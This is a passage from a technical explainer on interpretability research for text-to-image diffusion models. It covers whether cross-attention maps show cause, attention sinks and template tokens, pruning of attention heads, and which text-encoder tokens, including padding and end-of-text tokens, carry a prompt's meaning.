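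No single step is best for the whole picture. *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* (2025) describes word maps that emphasise broad context, such as a tennis court, at noisy steps and finer details at cleaner ones. *Unlocking Diffusion Hierarchies* (2026) reports a similar finding for maps that show which image positions resemble a chosen point. The best noise level was around 500 for one point and around 40 for another in the same picture. The map for a point on a dog covered mainly the ears at level 20 and the whole body at level 350, so averaging over levels mixes the ears with the whole body.

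Late steps can also make a map misleading. Once a dog is visible in the image, the network can match it with the word "dog" very well, whether or not the word still has any effect. Kong and colleagues got a better outline from a single pass over an almost noise-free photograph, with an mIoU of 37.9, than from 50 steps, with 34.5. So although Tang and colleagues found that every step improved DAAM's match with the finished objects, this doesn't show that the words were still acting at every step. In FLUX.1 [schnell], their effect seems to fade fast. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces the influences on 20 internal image features at each of the model's four steps, and attributes 89.9% of the total to the text side at the first step but only 5.4% at the last. A map that gives every step equal weight therefore includes steps at which the prompt has little effect. To find where a word acted, and not just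 where its object ended up, it helps to save the maps step by step and look at the early ones first.

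## Testing whether attention maps show cause

An attention map doesn't show whether the image would have been different without a particular word. To find out, a researcher has to change the attention weights, or the values they multiply, and generate the image again.

### Why a large weight can have a small effect

In this invented example, one image position in a U-Net divides its attention among three tokens.

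| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) |
| red | 0.15 | (10, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| cube | 0.05 | (0, 10) | (0, 0.5) |

The position receives the sum, (1.58, 0.5). The start token has more than five times the weight of "red" but supplies only 0.08 of the total.

The two ways of removing the start token give very different results. Setting its value to zero barely changes the output, which becomes (1.5, 0.5). Subtracting a large number from its score before the softmax instead reduces its weight to zero. Because the remaining weights must still add up to one, "red" rises to 0.75 and "cube" to 0.25, and the output becomes (7.5, 2.5), about five times as large as before. The start token added almost nothing to the output itself, but it reduced what the other two tokens added by taking up most of the weight.

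Many attention sinks may form because attention weights have to add up to one even when no token is relevant. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* that the surplus then goes to tokens that carry little information.

A token that contributes a lot in one layer may not matter to the finished picture, because other tokens can carry the same information and later layers can make up for its loss. A map can also highlight areas where its word had no useful effect. In one example from Chefer and colleagues, the prompt included a cat and a frog, but Stable Diffusion left out the frog. The map for "frog" still highlighted parts of the picture.

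A good test changes only the weights or values under study and keeps the prompt and seed fixed. It also compares the result with that of a random change of the same size, since almost any disturbance will alter the picture somewhat. It should measure prompt fidelity and visual change separately. If the prompt asks for a red cube on a table and the cube moves to the other side of the table, the picture has changed a great deal but still fits the prompt.

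### Copying maps from one prompt to another

Some of the best-known evidence that attention maps affect the picture comes from image editing. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) ran Google's Imagen model on two prompts, such as "lemon cake" and "pumpkin cake", with the same seed. At each denoising step, they replaced the second run's attention weights (M₂) with those from the first (M₁) but kept the second prompt's values (V₂), so the second run computed M₁V₂ instead of M₂V₂.

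The result was a pumpkin cake with the layout and background of the lemon cake. Even the lemons in the top-left corner had become pumpkins. When the team used the same seed without copying the maps, the cake had a completely different shape. Copying the maps therefore preserved the layout in a way that reusing the seed alone didn't.

The method also works on single words. Copying only the map for "butterfly" kept the butterfly while everything around it changed. Multiplying one word's map by a number between −2 and 2 made that word's effect stronger or weaker, such as more or less snow on a "snowy mountain". This is useful evidence of cause because the effect varies with the multiplier, which would be unlikely if changing the map merely disrupted the model.

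Copied attention maps can override the new prompt. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" and copied the maps at every step, the model drew a bicycle again. They got better results by copying the maps only in the early steps, which determine the composition. They give only example pictures, which don't show how often the method works.

The bicycle's return suggests that an attention map holds more than an object's location. In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this by training small classifiers on attention maps from prompts such as "a green car" and "a horse standing in the park". Each classifier used only the map to identify which of ten colours or ten animals the prompt named, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Average accuracy was 93% to 98% for the five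 animals they report in detail and 76% to 93% for five colours. Classifiers could sometimes identify the colour from the map for "car" too, with 80% accuracy for orange but only 16% for yellow, probably because the encoder's vector for "car" already contains some information about the colour.

A classifier can show that a map contains information, but not that the image model uses it. The team tested this more directly by editing images. When they copied the word's cross-attention maps in every layer, a dog didn't fully turn into a rabbit, and a black car didn't turn coral. Both edits worked when they didn't copy those maps. To keep the original shapes, they instead copied self-attention maps, which hold the weights between image positions. Doing this in layers 4 to 14 preserved the structure and still allowed the edit.

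Diffusion transformers seem to follow a similar pattern. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) describes a test that copies attention maps from a run with a real prompt into a run with an empty one. Copying the full maps reproduced the original picture most closely. Copying just the image-to-image block was enough to preserve the picture's geometry, while copying the text-to-text block had very little effect.

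Map swapping therefore shows that attention weights help determine the layout. But it replaces many weights at once, so it can't show which ones mattered. For example, it can't show whether the weights at a bright spot in the map for "cake" affected the layout.

### Removing the most-attended tokens

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, used a much narrower intervention on Stable Diffusion 3. For each attention head and denoising step, they calculated the average weight that every token received:

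m_j = (1/N) Σᵢ A_ij

Here A_ij is the weight that position i gives to token j, and N is the number of positions. They then removed the token with the highest average weight by subtracting 10,000 from its scores before the softmax. In layer 12, where attention was most concentrated, this reduced the top token's average share of attention from 9.5% to less than 0.001%.

The main test used the 553 GenEval prompts, with the same seed for each pair of pictures. Wu and Summa measured prompt fidelity with CLIP-T, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the picture. They measured visual change with LPIPS, a learned metric for the difference between two pictures that is 0 if they are identical.

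| Tokens removed per head | Layers | Change in CLIP-T | 95% interval | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −0.0005 | −0.0017 to +0.0007 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | −0.0001 to +0.0020 | 0.242 |
| 5 | 12 | +0.0011 | +0.0003 to +0.0020 | 0.314 |

All three changes in CLIP-T are smaller than 0.002, the threshold below which Wu and Summa had decided to treat a change as negligible, but the pictures looked different. To rule out a programming error, the team also generated 100 pictures using the modified code with the intervention switched off, and these matched the originals pixel for pixel.

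A separate test with 64 prompts compared removing the most-attended tokens with removing random ones. It used a stronger intervention, removing the same tokens from every head in layer 12. Removing the single most-attended token gave an LPIPS of 0.347, more than six times the 0.053 for a random token. With five tokens, the scores were 0.436 and 0.104, a ratio of about four.

This control removes the same number of tokens but not the same amount of attention. A random token usually receives only a tiny share of attention, so removing it disturbs the layer much less than removing a sink does. The sixfold difference is good evidence that heavily attended tokens affect the picture more than typical ones do, but not that sinks matter more than their share of attention would predict.

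The visual change also grew with the guidance scale. In the single-token test, LPIPS was 0.07 at a scale of 3, 0.19 at 7.5 and 0.31 at 12.

The finding on prompt fidelity relies on CLIP-T, a coarse measure that may barely change when an image shows three apples instead of the two in the prompt. GenEval includes an object detector to catch such errors, but Wu and Summa used only its prompts. They also checked the images with a separate question-answering model and found no loss of fidelity there either. HPS-v2, a score trained on human preferences, was more sensitive to heavier interventions. It was 0.005 lower than with random removal when they removed the top ten tokens and 0.020 lower when they removed the top fifty, while CLIP-T stayed about the same.

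In FLUX.1 [dev], Li, Yang and colleagues removed three positions that often act as attention sinks: one within the text, one at the boundary between text and image, and one at the bottom-left corner of the image. The official GenEval score fell from 67.1 to 64.8, but the score on DPG-Bench, which uses longer and more detailed prompts, rose from 83.7 to 84.2. The sinks in FLUX.1 may therefore help a little with objects, counts and positions, but the model can mostly do without them.

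The same team compared three interventions on the 50 heads whose attention was most concentrated on a single token. The table gives the average change across four scores for prompt fidelity and image quality.

| Intervention | FLUX.1 [dev] | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce attention to the sinks | −0.19% | −0.36% |
| Set the sinks' values to zero | −0.71% | −0.58% |
| Remove the heads entirely | −4.19% | −2.36% |

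Removing the heads does the most damage, but much of it has little to do with sinks. In Z-Image, removing the 50 most concentrated heads lowered GenEval from 76.2 to 72.9, while removing 50 random heads lowered it to 74.0, so about two-thirds of the loss comes from losing 50 heads of any kind. Li, Yang and colleagues also caution that sinks often sit at special positions, such as boundaries and corners, so a drop in the score may not be due to the sink behaviour.

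Some image models do depend on a sink. Infinity-2B, an autoregressive model that builds a picture from coarse to fine, gives a great deal of attention to its first token, which represents the whole canvas. Removing that token from the second of 13 stages onwards lowered the model's GenEval score from 64.6 to 11.4, but starting at the fifth stage lowered it only to 62.9.

### Template tokens in Qwen-Image

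Wu and Summa found that almost all the sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 were text tokens, but they didn't identify which ones, so the sinks could include real words, punctuation or padding tokens. Li and colleagues identified the sinks in Qwen-Image as template tokens, which the pipeline adds after every prompt. These tokens receive much of the attention that image positions give to text. The same is true in two other models that use a chat model as their encoder.

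| Model | Prompts | Average prompt tokens | Template tokens | Template share of image-to-text attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | GenEval | 7.9 | 5 | 76% |
| Qwen-Image | DPG-Bench | 82.1 | 5 | 29% |
| Krea-2-Turbo | GenEval | 7.9 | 5 | 67% |
| FLUX.2 | GenEval | 8.1 | 33 | 92% |

Template tokens get a smaller share of the attention on DPG-Bench than on GenEval because DPG-Bench prompts are longer and have more tokens. But each template token gets 7.2 times as much attention as a prompt token on DPG-Bench, slightly more than the 6.4 times on GenEval.

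Template tokens carry almost no information about the prompt when they leave the encoder. Li and colleagues averaged them over 100 prompts and replaced the template tokens of 40 other prompts with that average. The median similarity between the original and altered pictures was 0.99, on a scale where 1 means the same image features. A few altered pictures had the wrong object or count, and some became a portrait of a person, which the model also draws from an empty prompt. Stronger guidance corrected most of these errors.

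Text tokens in a diffusion transformer change from layer to layer, so Li and colleagues also looked at what happens inside the network. From the earlier experiments alone, the template tokens would have looked like harmless sinks. The team used a fast version of Qwen-Image-2512 that normally takes two denoising steps, but ran only one to keep the noise level the same.

The researchers ran the model on "An apple" and on "A banana", then copied queries, keys and values from the banana run into the apple run, one at a time across the model's 1,440 attention heads. If the heads that attend most to the prompt determine what the object is, copying those first should quickly produce a banana. Instead, the picture drifted towards the portrait that the model produces by default. When the researchers started with the heads that attend least to the prompt, the apple became a banana after about 18% of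 the heads (roughly 260) had been copied. The pattern was the same for other pairs of objects, and in FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo.

**Blocking attention.** Next, they blocked the template tokens from attending to either the prompt or the image, starting with the first layer and adding one layer at a time. Blocking attention to the prompt left the apple largely intact. Blocking attention to the image also had little effect in the first layer alone, but the apple disappeared once they blocked the second layer too.

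From this, Li and colleagues infer that information about the word "apple" moves in three stages. In the first layer, it passes from the prompt to the image positions. In the second, it passes from the image positions to the template tokens. In later layers, the image positions can get it back from the template tokens, so they no longer need to attend much to the word itself. The team calls the template tokens "implicit semantic registers" because they store what the object is, although nobody designed them to.

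The evidence that template tokens take in information from the image is fairly good. The claim that they are the main store of the object's identity is weaker, for three reasons:

- The heads that attend least to the prompt aren't necessarily those that attend most to the template. Many of them mainly connect image positions with one another, and copying a head also copies its image information from the banana run.
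- When the team copied only the template tokens' queries, keys and values, the picture soon changed drastically but never became a banana. Copying only those of the prompt tokens didn't produce one either. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt tokens, and especially the image positions, also carry part of the object's identity.
- In the blocking test, the two cuts differ greatly in size. "An apple" has two prompt tokens, whereas the other cut removes the entire image. Li and colleagues report no random cut of equal size, so some of the damage may simply reflect how much they removed.

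The tests of identity also use simple prompts and a single denoising step. They don't show whether template tokens hold information about several objects, their colours or their positions, and they don't show that the tokens store anything from one step to the next. Text tokens are reset at each step, so in a longer run the template tokens would have to get information about the object from the image again each time.

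### What the heads and layers do

The head-swapping experiment also suggests that different depths have different jobs. Of the roughly 270 heads that came first in the successful order, 89 were in the first ten layers, 85 in the last ten and 96 in the forty between. Copying only the early group turned the apple cleanly into a banana. The middle group changed almost nothing, and the late group produced a banana with some distortion. Li and colleagues conclude that the early layers settle what the object is, the middle layers carry that information forward, and the late layers refine the picture. (Causal tracing, which restores one layer's activations at a time, addresses the same question more directly.)

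Other heads attend almost entirely between image positions. Switching off even a small fraction of them broke the picture into unrelated patches. These heads seem to make the parts of a picture fit together, whatever it shows.

Li and colleagues then used their results to reduce the computation the model needs. They permanently removed heads for the last 80% of the denoising steps, starting with those that attend most to the prompt. For one pruning budget, they also tried two other ways of choosing which heads to remove. HPSv3 is another score trained on human preferences.

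| Heads removed, of 1,440 | How they chose them | GenEval | HPSv3 | Attention computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 76.1 | 9.56 | 0% |
| 216 | most attention to the prompt | 75.8 | 9.47 | 12.0% |
| 288 | most attention to the prompt | 75.5 | 9.29 | 16.0% |
| 288 | most attention to the template | 69.6 | 8.03 | 16.0% |
| 288 | at random | 51.3 | 4.86 | 16.0% |
| 360 | most attention to the prompt | 74.7 | 8.76 | 20.0% |
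| 400 | most attention to the prompt | 74.0 | 8.44 | 22.2% |

This result casts doubt on attention maps as evidence of cause. After the first fifth of the run, the heads that would give the strongest maps for "apple" are the ones that matter least to the image. The earlier steps are more sensitive, so these heads may well matter there.

Removing the heads that attend most to the template lowered the score by 6.5 points, but removing random heads lowered it by 24.8. This is probably because random removal hits many of the heads that keep the image coherent. The heads that attend most to the template matter more than those that attend most to the prompt, but they are far from the most important in the network.

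### Do the two findings conflict?

Wu and Summa found that Stable Diffusion 3 can preserve the content of a prompt even without the tokens that receive the most attention. Li and colleagues found that in Qwen-Image, the text tokens that receive the most attention help carry that content. The two experiments were quite different, so the results may not contradict each other.

Stable Diffusion 3's encoders, CLIP and T5, use no chat template, so the model lacks the tokens that Li and colleagues studied. The interventions also differ in strength. In their main test, Wu and Summa removed one to five tokens per head in at most three layers, so the other layers could still supply the missing information. Li and colleagues' changes accumulated over many heads or layers. The outcome measures differ too, since CLIP-T measures whether the picture broadly fits the prompt, while the apple-and-banana test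 checks whether one particular object is present.

Both papers find that a high attention weight is a poor guide to what a token or head does. In Stable Diffusion 3, the tokens with the highest attention weights affect the picture's look much more than its fit with the prompt. In Qwen-Image, the heads that attend most to the prompt contribute surprisingly little to the object's identity.

Neither paper includes the experiment that would settle whether the template tokens are the main store of information about objects. It would block attention from the image positions in Qwen-Image to the template tokens in every layer, compare this with blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere, and score the results with GenEval's object detector. Blocking the template tokens should make objects missing or incorrect if these tokens are the main store, but should leave most objects correct if they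 are one store among several.

### Suppressing sinks during training

Sinks might also be a symptom of poor training, in which case removing them should improve the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *TSGate*. They trained small diffusion transformers on captions with fixed headings such as "Summary", "Setting" and "Mood". Heading markers and separators became sinks, receiving more than 20 times as much attention as an average token. The models produced good images from captions in this format but much worse ones from ordinary prompts, which have no headings.

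One known remedy is a gate, which multiplies each attention output by a learned number between 0 and 1. In a standard gate, this number depends only on the token's current state. TSGate adds a term that depends on the denoising step:

G = σ(C + B(t))

Here C comes from the token's state, B(t) comes from the step, and σ maps their sum to a value between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each design and scored it on DPG-Bench, once with the original prompts and once with prompts rewritten in the training format.

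| Model | Strength of sinks in the first layer | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | strongest | 55.5 | 78.6 |
| Standard gate | weakest | 59.0 | 78.3 |
| TSGate | in between | 60.7 | 79.4 |

The model with the weakest sinks wasn't the best, so sink strength alone doesn't explain quality. Zhang and colleagues point instead to the early steps, when the image is still mostly noise and the prompt has to determine its contents. At the noisiest step, image positions in TSGate placed 15.9 percentage points more of their attention on the text than in the model with the standard gate, and 7.8 points more than in the model without a gate.

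That is a correlation across three trained models. To test timing more directly, the team reversed the order of the step-dependent terms in the trained TSGate model, so that the early steps got the late values. On 200 original prompts, the DPG-Bench score fell by 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 4.3. Giving every step the same average value lowered the score by only 0.9 points, and the interval included zero. Timing seems to matter, but less than one might expect from the attention curves. The test also changed the gates, not the attention weights, so it doesn't prove that early attention to the text caused the better pictures.

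Li, Yang and colleagues tried the opposite approach and added one trainable token, with no meaning of its own, to FLUX.1 to absorb surplus attention. They left the rest of the model unchanged. Its GenEval score rose from 67.1 to 68.9. But the new token was the strongest sink in only 0.53% of the heads, and the old sinks barely weakened, so it's doubtful that moving attention away from them caused the gain.

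### A checklist for published attention maps

Papers often describe attention maps as evidence of influence. Tang and colleagues, for example, present DAAM as measuring which parts of a picture a word influences most, though their tests against outlines and human ratings didn't involve changing any weights. When a paper does make a causal claim, these questions help in judging it:

- Did the researchers change the attention weights, the values, or both? Blocking a weight sends the attention to other tokens, so its effect can be much larger than that of zeroing the value.
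- Did they keep the prompt, seed, sampler and guidance scale fixed, and did their modified code reproduce the original picture when they switched the intervention off?
- Did they compare the result with a random change of the same size? Ideally, the random change should remove as much attention as the real one, and not just as many tokens.
- Did they measure prompt fidelity separately from visual change, with a test that can detect the relevant errors? CLIP-T may miss a wrong count that an object detector would catch.
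- Did the intervention produce the predicted result, such as a banana in place of an apple, or did it only damage the picture?
- How many prompts, seeds and denoising steps did they test, and does the model have the same kind of text encoder as the one the reader wants to understand?

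## Finding which tokens carry the meaning

The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the meaning of "cube" may be in one piece of the word, in a neighbouring word, or in a token that the user never typed. The tests of attention maps relied on the assumption that it is in the token labelled "cube". To find out where it is, researchers change the text embedding directly.

### Replacing vectors with blanks

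The basic test keeps a few of the prompt's vectors, blanks out the rest and generates a picture from what is left. Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025), in *Padding Tone*, do this in four steps:

1. Run the full prompt through the text encoder and save the vectors, h₁ to h_N.
2. Run an equally long sequence of nothing but padding tokens through the encoder. Its vectors, p₁ to p_N, are the blanks.
3. Choose a set of tokens to study. Keep hᵢ for the tokens in the set and use pᵢ at every other position.
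4. Generate a picture from the mixed embedding, with the same seed as before.

The blanks contain nothing from the prompt, but they are still ordinary encoder output, which zeros or random numbers are not.

The test can show whether a token is sufficient or necessary. Suppose the prompt is "a red cube", with "cube" split into "cu" and "be". If the model still draws a cube when everything except "cu" is blank, then "cu" is sufficient. If it also draws a cube when only "cu" is blank, then "cu" isn't necessary, because another vector holds the same information. A token can be sufficient without being necessary, so researchers who claim that a token "carries" a word should specify which property they tested.

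### The end-of-text token in CLIP

CLIP reads a prompt from left to right, so a token's vector can contain information only from that token and the ones before it. The end-of-text token follows the last word, so its vector can contain information from the whole prompt. CLIP's training encourages this by comparing that vector with the picture. Stable Diffusion 1.5 fills the remaining positions with more end-of-text tokens. If each word of "a blue bird" is one token, the embedding has one start token, three word tokens and 73 end-of-text tokens.

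Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, tested what Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates when the words and the end tokens come from different prompts. They exchanged the end tokens within 3,000 pairs of prompts, so that, for example, the words "a brown chair" came with the end tokens of "a blue bird". In two variants, they exchanged only the keys or only the values that cross-attention computes from the end tokens. They then scored how well each picture matched both prompts. The table gives the scores from BLIP-VQA, a question-answering model that estimates the probability that a picture shows what a prompt describes.

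| What they exchanged | Match with the words | Match with the end tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Values only | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Keys only | 0.71 | 0.24 |

When both are exchanged, the picture fits the prompt that supplied the end tokens better than the one that supplied the words, and two other measures show the same result. The difference is moderate, and the words keep some influence. In the example, the model drew a bird with some of the chair's brown. Yi and colleagues suggest that the end tokens determine the shape early on, so the words can no longer produce a chair, but they can still affect the bird's colour.

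The variants show that the end tokens affect the image mostly through their values. Swapping their keys, which changes how much attention they get, has a much smaller effect. An attention map therefore misses most of their influence.

End tokens affect the picture partly because there are so many of them. When Yi and colleagues repeated the words of a prompt to leave fewer positions for end tokens, the pictures moved back towards the words. But *STEDiff* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a single end token gave a picture similar to the full prompt's. In *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025), pictures generated from the end token alone in SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, matched the prompt 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the full embedding.

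In models that rely on CLIP, zeroing the vector for "bird" may well leave the bird in the picture. When Yi and colleagues zeroed all the word vectors, the BLIP-VQA score was still 0.75, against 0.90 for the intact prompt. When they zeroed the end tokens instead, the score fell to 0.54.

### When padding tokens carry content

Language models normally ignore padding, but many image models process it like any other text. *Padding Tone* tested six models on 500 prompts with ten seeds each. It generated one set of pictures from the words with blank padding, and another from the original padding with blanks in place of the words. The table shows each set's kernel inception distance (KID) from the full prompt's pictures. KID compares the features an image-recognition network finds in two sets of pictures, and a lower value means the sets are more similar.

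| Model | Text encoder during training | Words only | Padding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | trained with the image model | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | adapted for image generation | 7.37 | 0.48 |

Padding vectors contain almost nothing useful when they leave a frozen encoder. Stable Diffusion XL, the sixth model, showed the same pattern. In LLaMA-UNet, which combines an adapted LLaMA language model with a U-Net, the padding alone reproduces the pictures better than the words do. Most of the content is in the first fifth of the padding, just after the prompt.

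The two groups of models differ in more than their training, but LLaMA-UNet provides a more direct test. Its developers adapted LLaMA by adding a small set of weights. As the researchers gradually scaled these weights down, fewer padding tokens carried content. The encoder therefore seems to have learned during image training to put content into the padding tokens.

The result for Stable Diffusion 2 may seem to conflict with the strong influence of end tokens in version 1.5. Much of the conflict probably comes from different definitions of padding. *Padding Tone* treats the end token as a special case, while Yi and colleagues exchanged every position after the prompt, all of which held end tokens.

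Padding tokens that carry no meaning when they leave the text encoder can still gain it later, through the joint attention of a diffusion transformer. To test this in FLUX, the team ran the full prompt alongside a prompt of pure padding and replaced chosen tokens in the full prompt with padding from the other run, before every attention block and at every denoising step. They then measured each image's CLIP similarity to the full prompt's image. Images made with only the prompt's words intact scored 0.91, those with only its padding intact scored 0.72, and those from a completely blank prompt scored 0.46.

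In FLUX, the padding tokens carry different information from the prompt's words. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone produced a cosy-looking image that didn't fit the prompt well. For "two dogs writing poetry", it kept several visual features but lost the writing. The template tokens in Qwen-Image play a similar role.

Padding becomes more important when the user supplies a reference image. Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, studied FLUX.2 with instructions such as "draw a chair in this color", where only the reference shows the colour. They copied text-token activations from one run into another with the same instruction but a different reference, and checked which properties carried over to the second run's image.

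| Activations copied | Colour transferred | Style transferred | Person's identity transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text tokens | 92.0% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| Padding only | 85.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| Instruction only | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

Colour and style evidently pass from the reference image into the padding tokens, and from there into the new image. A face passes mainly from the reference image directly to the new one. Blocking the new image's attention to the reference destroyed the person's identity in 76.7% of cases. Blocking the text tokens' attention to the reference also destroyed it in 45.6%, so the two routes aren't completely separate.

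### Which piece of a word holds its meaning

Kaplan and colleagues applied the blanking test to one token at a time for words that the tokenizer splits. They picked out the lexical items (words or fixed phrases that express one concept) in 1,053 prompts from two standard test sets. They then generated pictures from each token's vector with everything else blank, and a vision-language model judged whether the item appeared.

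FLUX.1 [schnell] splits "pelican" into the tokens "pe", "lic" and "an". The vector for "lic" produces a pelican on its own, but the vectors for the other two don't. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" is enough to produce the whole bridge. The team calls such tokens representative. About 89% of items had at least one, and most of those had only one or two. Among items of two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens weren't representative.

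The location depends on how the encoder reads.

| Image model | Encoder | Reading direction | Where an item's meaning usually sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | T5 | both ways | one or two tokens, anywhere in the item |
| SANA | Gemma | left to right | the item's last token |
| SDXL-Turbo | CLIP | left to right | largely the end-of-text token, sometimes the item's last token |

In SDXL-Turbo, 55% of items had no representative token. For T5, nobody has found a reliable rule for which piece of a split word will be representative. Neither the piece's resemblance to the full word nor how often the two occur together predicts it well. A researcher who maps only the first piece could therefore be studying a vector that carries almost no meaning, and averaging the maps of all the pieces can dilute the map of the representative one.

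Blanking the other tokens does little harm. Kaplan and colleagues did this for 339 prompts, and nearly all the pictures that had matched their prompts still did. The overall success rate rose from 83.5% to 87.0%. That is only about 12 more prompts, and the team already knew which tokens worked on their own, so the improvement needs to be tested on more prompts. A simple classifier can predict which tokens are redundant with 83% accuracy from the vectors alone. Using it would avoid generating a picture for each token.

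No single token produces the other 11% of items. In 88% of these cases, the item was also missing when the team used all its tokens together. To find out whether the encoder or the image network caused the failures, they had T5's decoder describe the item from its vectors. The description was correct in 67% of cases. For "tuba", the decoder described a musical instrument played by blowing into the mouthpiece, but the image model didn't draw one. Most of these failures therefore seem to arise after the encoder.

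### When one word changes another

A word's vector can also contain information about other items in the prompt. Kaplan and colleagues compared pictures from an item's vector in its full prompt with pictures from the same item encoded alone. If a second item from the prompt appeared only in the first set, information had flowed between the two items. In FLUX.1 [schnell], this happened in 10.7% of 15,950 pairs. It did not happen in "a green dog", where the vector for "dog" showed no trace of green. In SANA, which has a left-to-right encoder, the rate was higher, at 17.5%.

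Some of this flow is useful, but it can give a word the wrong meaning. The vector for "pool" produces a billiard table in "a pool by a table" but a swimming pool in "a pool by a chair". The team collected 110 prompts whose meaning is clear to people but which the model gets wrong. In 93% of them, the error was visible in pictures made from the ambiguous item's vectors alone.

The remedy is to encode the item separately, together with any words that directly describe it, and put the resulting vectors into the full prompt. This reduced wrong meanings from 94% to 14% in FLUX.1 [schnell] and from 79% to 20% in FLUX.1 [dev]. The team chose these prompts for their errors, so the starting rates don't show how often ordinary prompts go wrong. But the repair is good evidence that the item's vectors cause the errors, since it changes only those vectors and brings back the predicted object.

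### Watching the encoder build a scene

The blanking test examines the encoder's final output. To see how that output develops, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, generated pictures from the encoder's intermediate layers. They stop the encoder after layer l, take the vectors of all tokens, including padding, and apply the encoder's final normalisation, which rescales them to the range that the image network expects. The image network then generates a picture as usual:

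I = Diff(ln(hˡ))

Here hˡ is the list of vectors after layer l, ln is the final normalisation, and Diff is the whole denoising process. The method needs no training. Without the normalisation, the pictures aren't coherent.

The team used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a CLIP encoder, and DeepFloyd IF, a U-Net model with a T5 encoder. They generated pictures from every fourth layer with four seeds, and people or GPT-4V answered questions about what each picture showed. The main results cover prompts for which the model's final picture was correct.

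In DeepFloyd, simple prompts produced correct images at earlier layers than complex ones. Single objects usually appeared between layers 4 and 16, coloured objects between layers 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects only around layers 20 to 24. "A cow" was complete by layer 8, but "a pink snail and an orange donut" was correct only at layer 24. Before that, the pictures often contained the right objects and colours in the wrong combinations. Toker and colleagues call this early stage a "bag of concepts". For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave clouds as frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud.

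Rare words also needed more layers. Common animals such as the kangaroo appeared by about layer 8, while the dik-dik, a small antelope, emerged mainly in the top layers. With T5, the pictures tended to show a generic animal first, then a mammal, then the right species. With CLIP, the first recognisable picture already resembled the final animal.

More layers don't always help. About 80% of the simple prompts that ended in failure had produced a correct picture at an earlier layer. Other errors were present at every layer. For example, the bear in "a black bird and a green bear" was always black, perhaps because "black bear" is such a common phrase.

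These pictures show the information that the image network can use from each encoder layer, which may be less than the encoder has computed. The image network learned only from final-layer vectors, so layer 8 could contain the right relation in a form that the network can't use. By the last layer, the encoder's output clearly specifies which object is on which. Whether the image network needs that information is a separate question.

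### Removing the context

Spingarn and colleagues tested this by replacing every vector in a prompt with an average over unrelated sentences. In an invented example, the vector for "box" might be (4, 1) after "white" and (4, −1) after "black". The average, (4, 0), keeps what the two vectors share and loses the colour. The team built three embeddings this way, each keeping a little more than the last.

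- **Bag of tokens.** Each token's vector is its average over sentences that contain the token anywhere. The piece "cu" is averaged over whatever words it occurs in.
- **Bag of words.** Pieces of a split word are averaged only over sentences that contain the whole word, so "cu" keeps the information that it belongs to "cube".
- **Bag of position-tagged words.** The average also uses only sentences in which the word stands at the same position as in the prompt. For "red" in "a red cube", these are sentences with "red" as the second token.

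The last version works because encoders include each token's position in its vector. The team could usually tell the exact position from the vector alone. "A white box on a black box" and "a black box on a white box" therefore get different embeddings, even though no vector for "box" contains its colour.

The sentences came from two large caption collections, and a language model wrote more sentences for rare tokens and for words split into several tokens. Vectors for an empty prompt filled the remaining positions. The image models were Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 [schnell] and the four-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 Klein, and none were retrained. For each prompt, the vision-language model Gemma-3 compared an image generated from the contextless embedding with one generated from the full embedding. It first judged whether either image fitted the prompt significantly better and, if so,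 which one.

The main measure is the non-inferiority rate, the percentage of comparisons in which Gemma-3 didn't choose the full embedding. Ties count as successes, so the last column gives a baseline, the percentage in which Gemma-3 didn't choose the position-tagged words. If the two embeddings were equally good, the last two columns would match.

| Model | Test prompts | Bag of tokens | Bag of words | Position-tagged words | Full embedding |
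|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | DrawBench | 42 | 59 | 63 | 72 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | GenEval | 44 | 69 | 69 | 74 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | MS-COCO | 46 | 50 | 71 | 78 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | DrawBench | 39 | 41 | 56 | 79 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | GenEval | 53 | 59 | 74 | 82 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | MS-COCO | 55 | 57 | 65 | 82 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | DrawBench | 31 | 41 | 54 | 85 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | GenEval | 33 | 44 | 67 | 97 |
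| FLUX.2 Klein | MS-COCO | 43 | 57 | 67 | 91 |

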